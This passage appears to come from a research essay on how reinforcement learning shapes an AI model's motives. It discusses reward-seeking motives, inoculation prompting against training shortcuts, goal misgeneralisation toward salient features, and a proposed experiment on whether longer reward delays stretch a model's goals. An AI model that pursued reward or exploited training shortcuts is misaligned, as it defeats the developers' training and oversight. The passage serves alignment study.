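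Which motive emerges may therefore depend on what the model was like before reinforcement learning and on details of the training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training can favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable there, could help a well-intentioned model score nearly as well as a reward-seeking one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features played an important role in how the agents' goals generalised. For example, an agent that had always found its reward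 next to a red door might later head for red doors.

The effect of task length needs its own experiments, because long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose influence on models Apollo wants to study. Researchers could train copies of one model on tasks that differ only in the delay before the reward, using the same total computation, and then offer each copy an investment that pays off long after its longest training task would have ended. If the copies trained with longer delays invested more often without being told to consider that period, the training would have extended the range of their goals as well as their skills.
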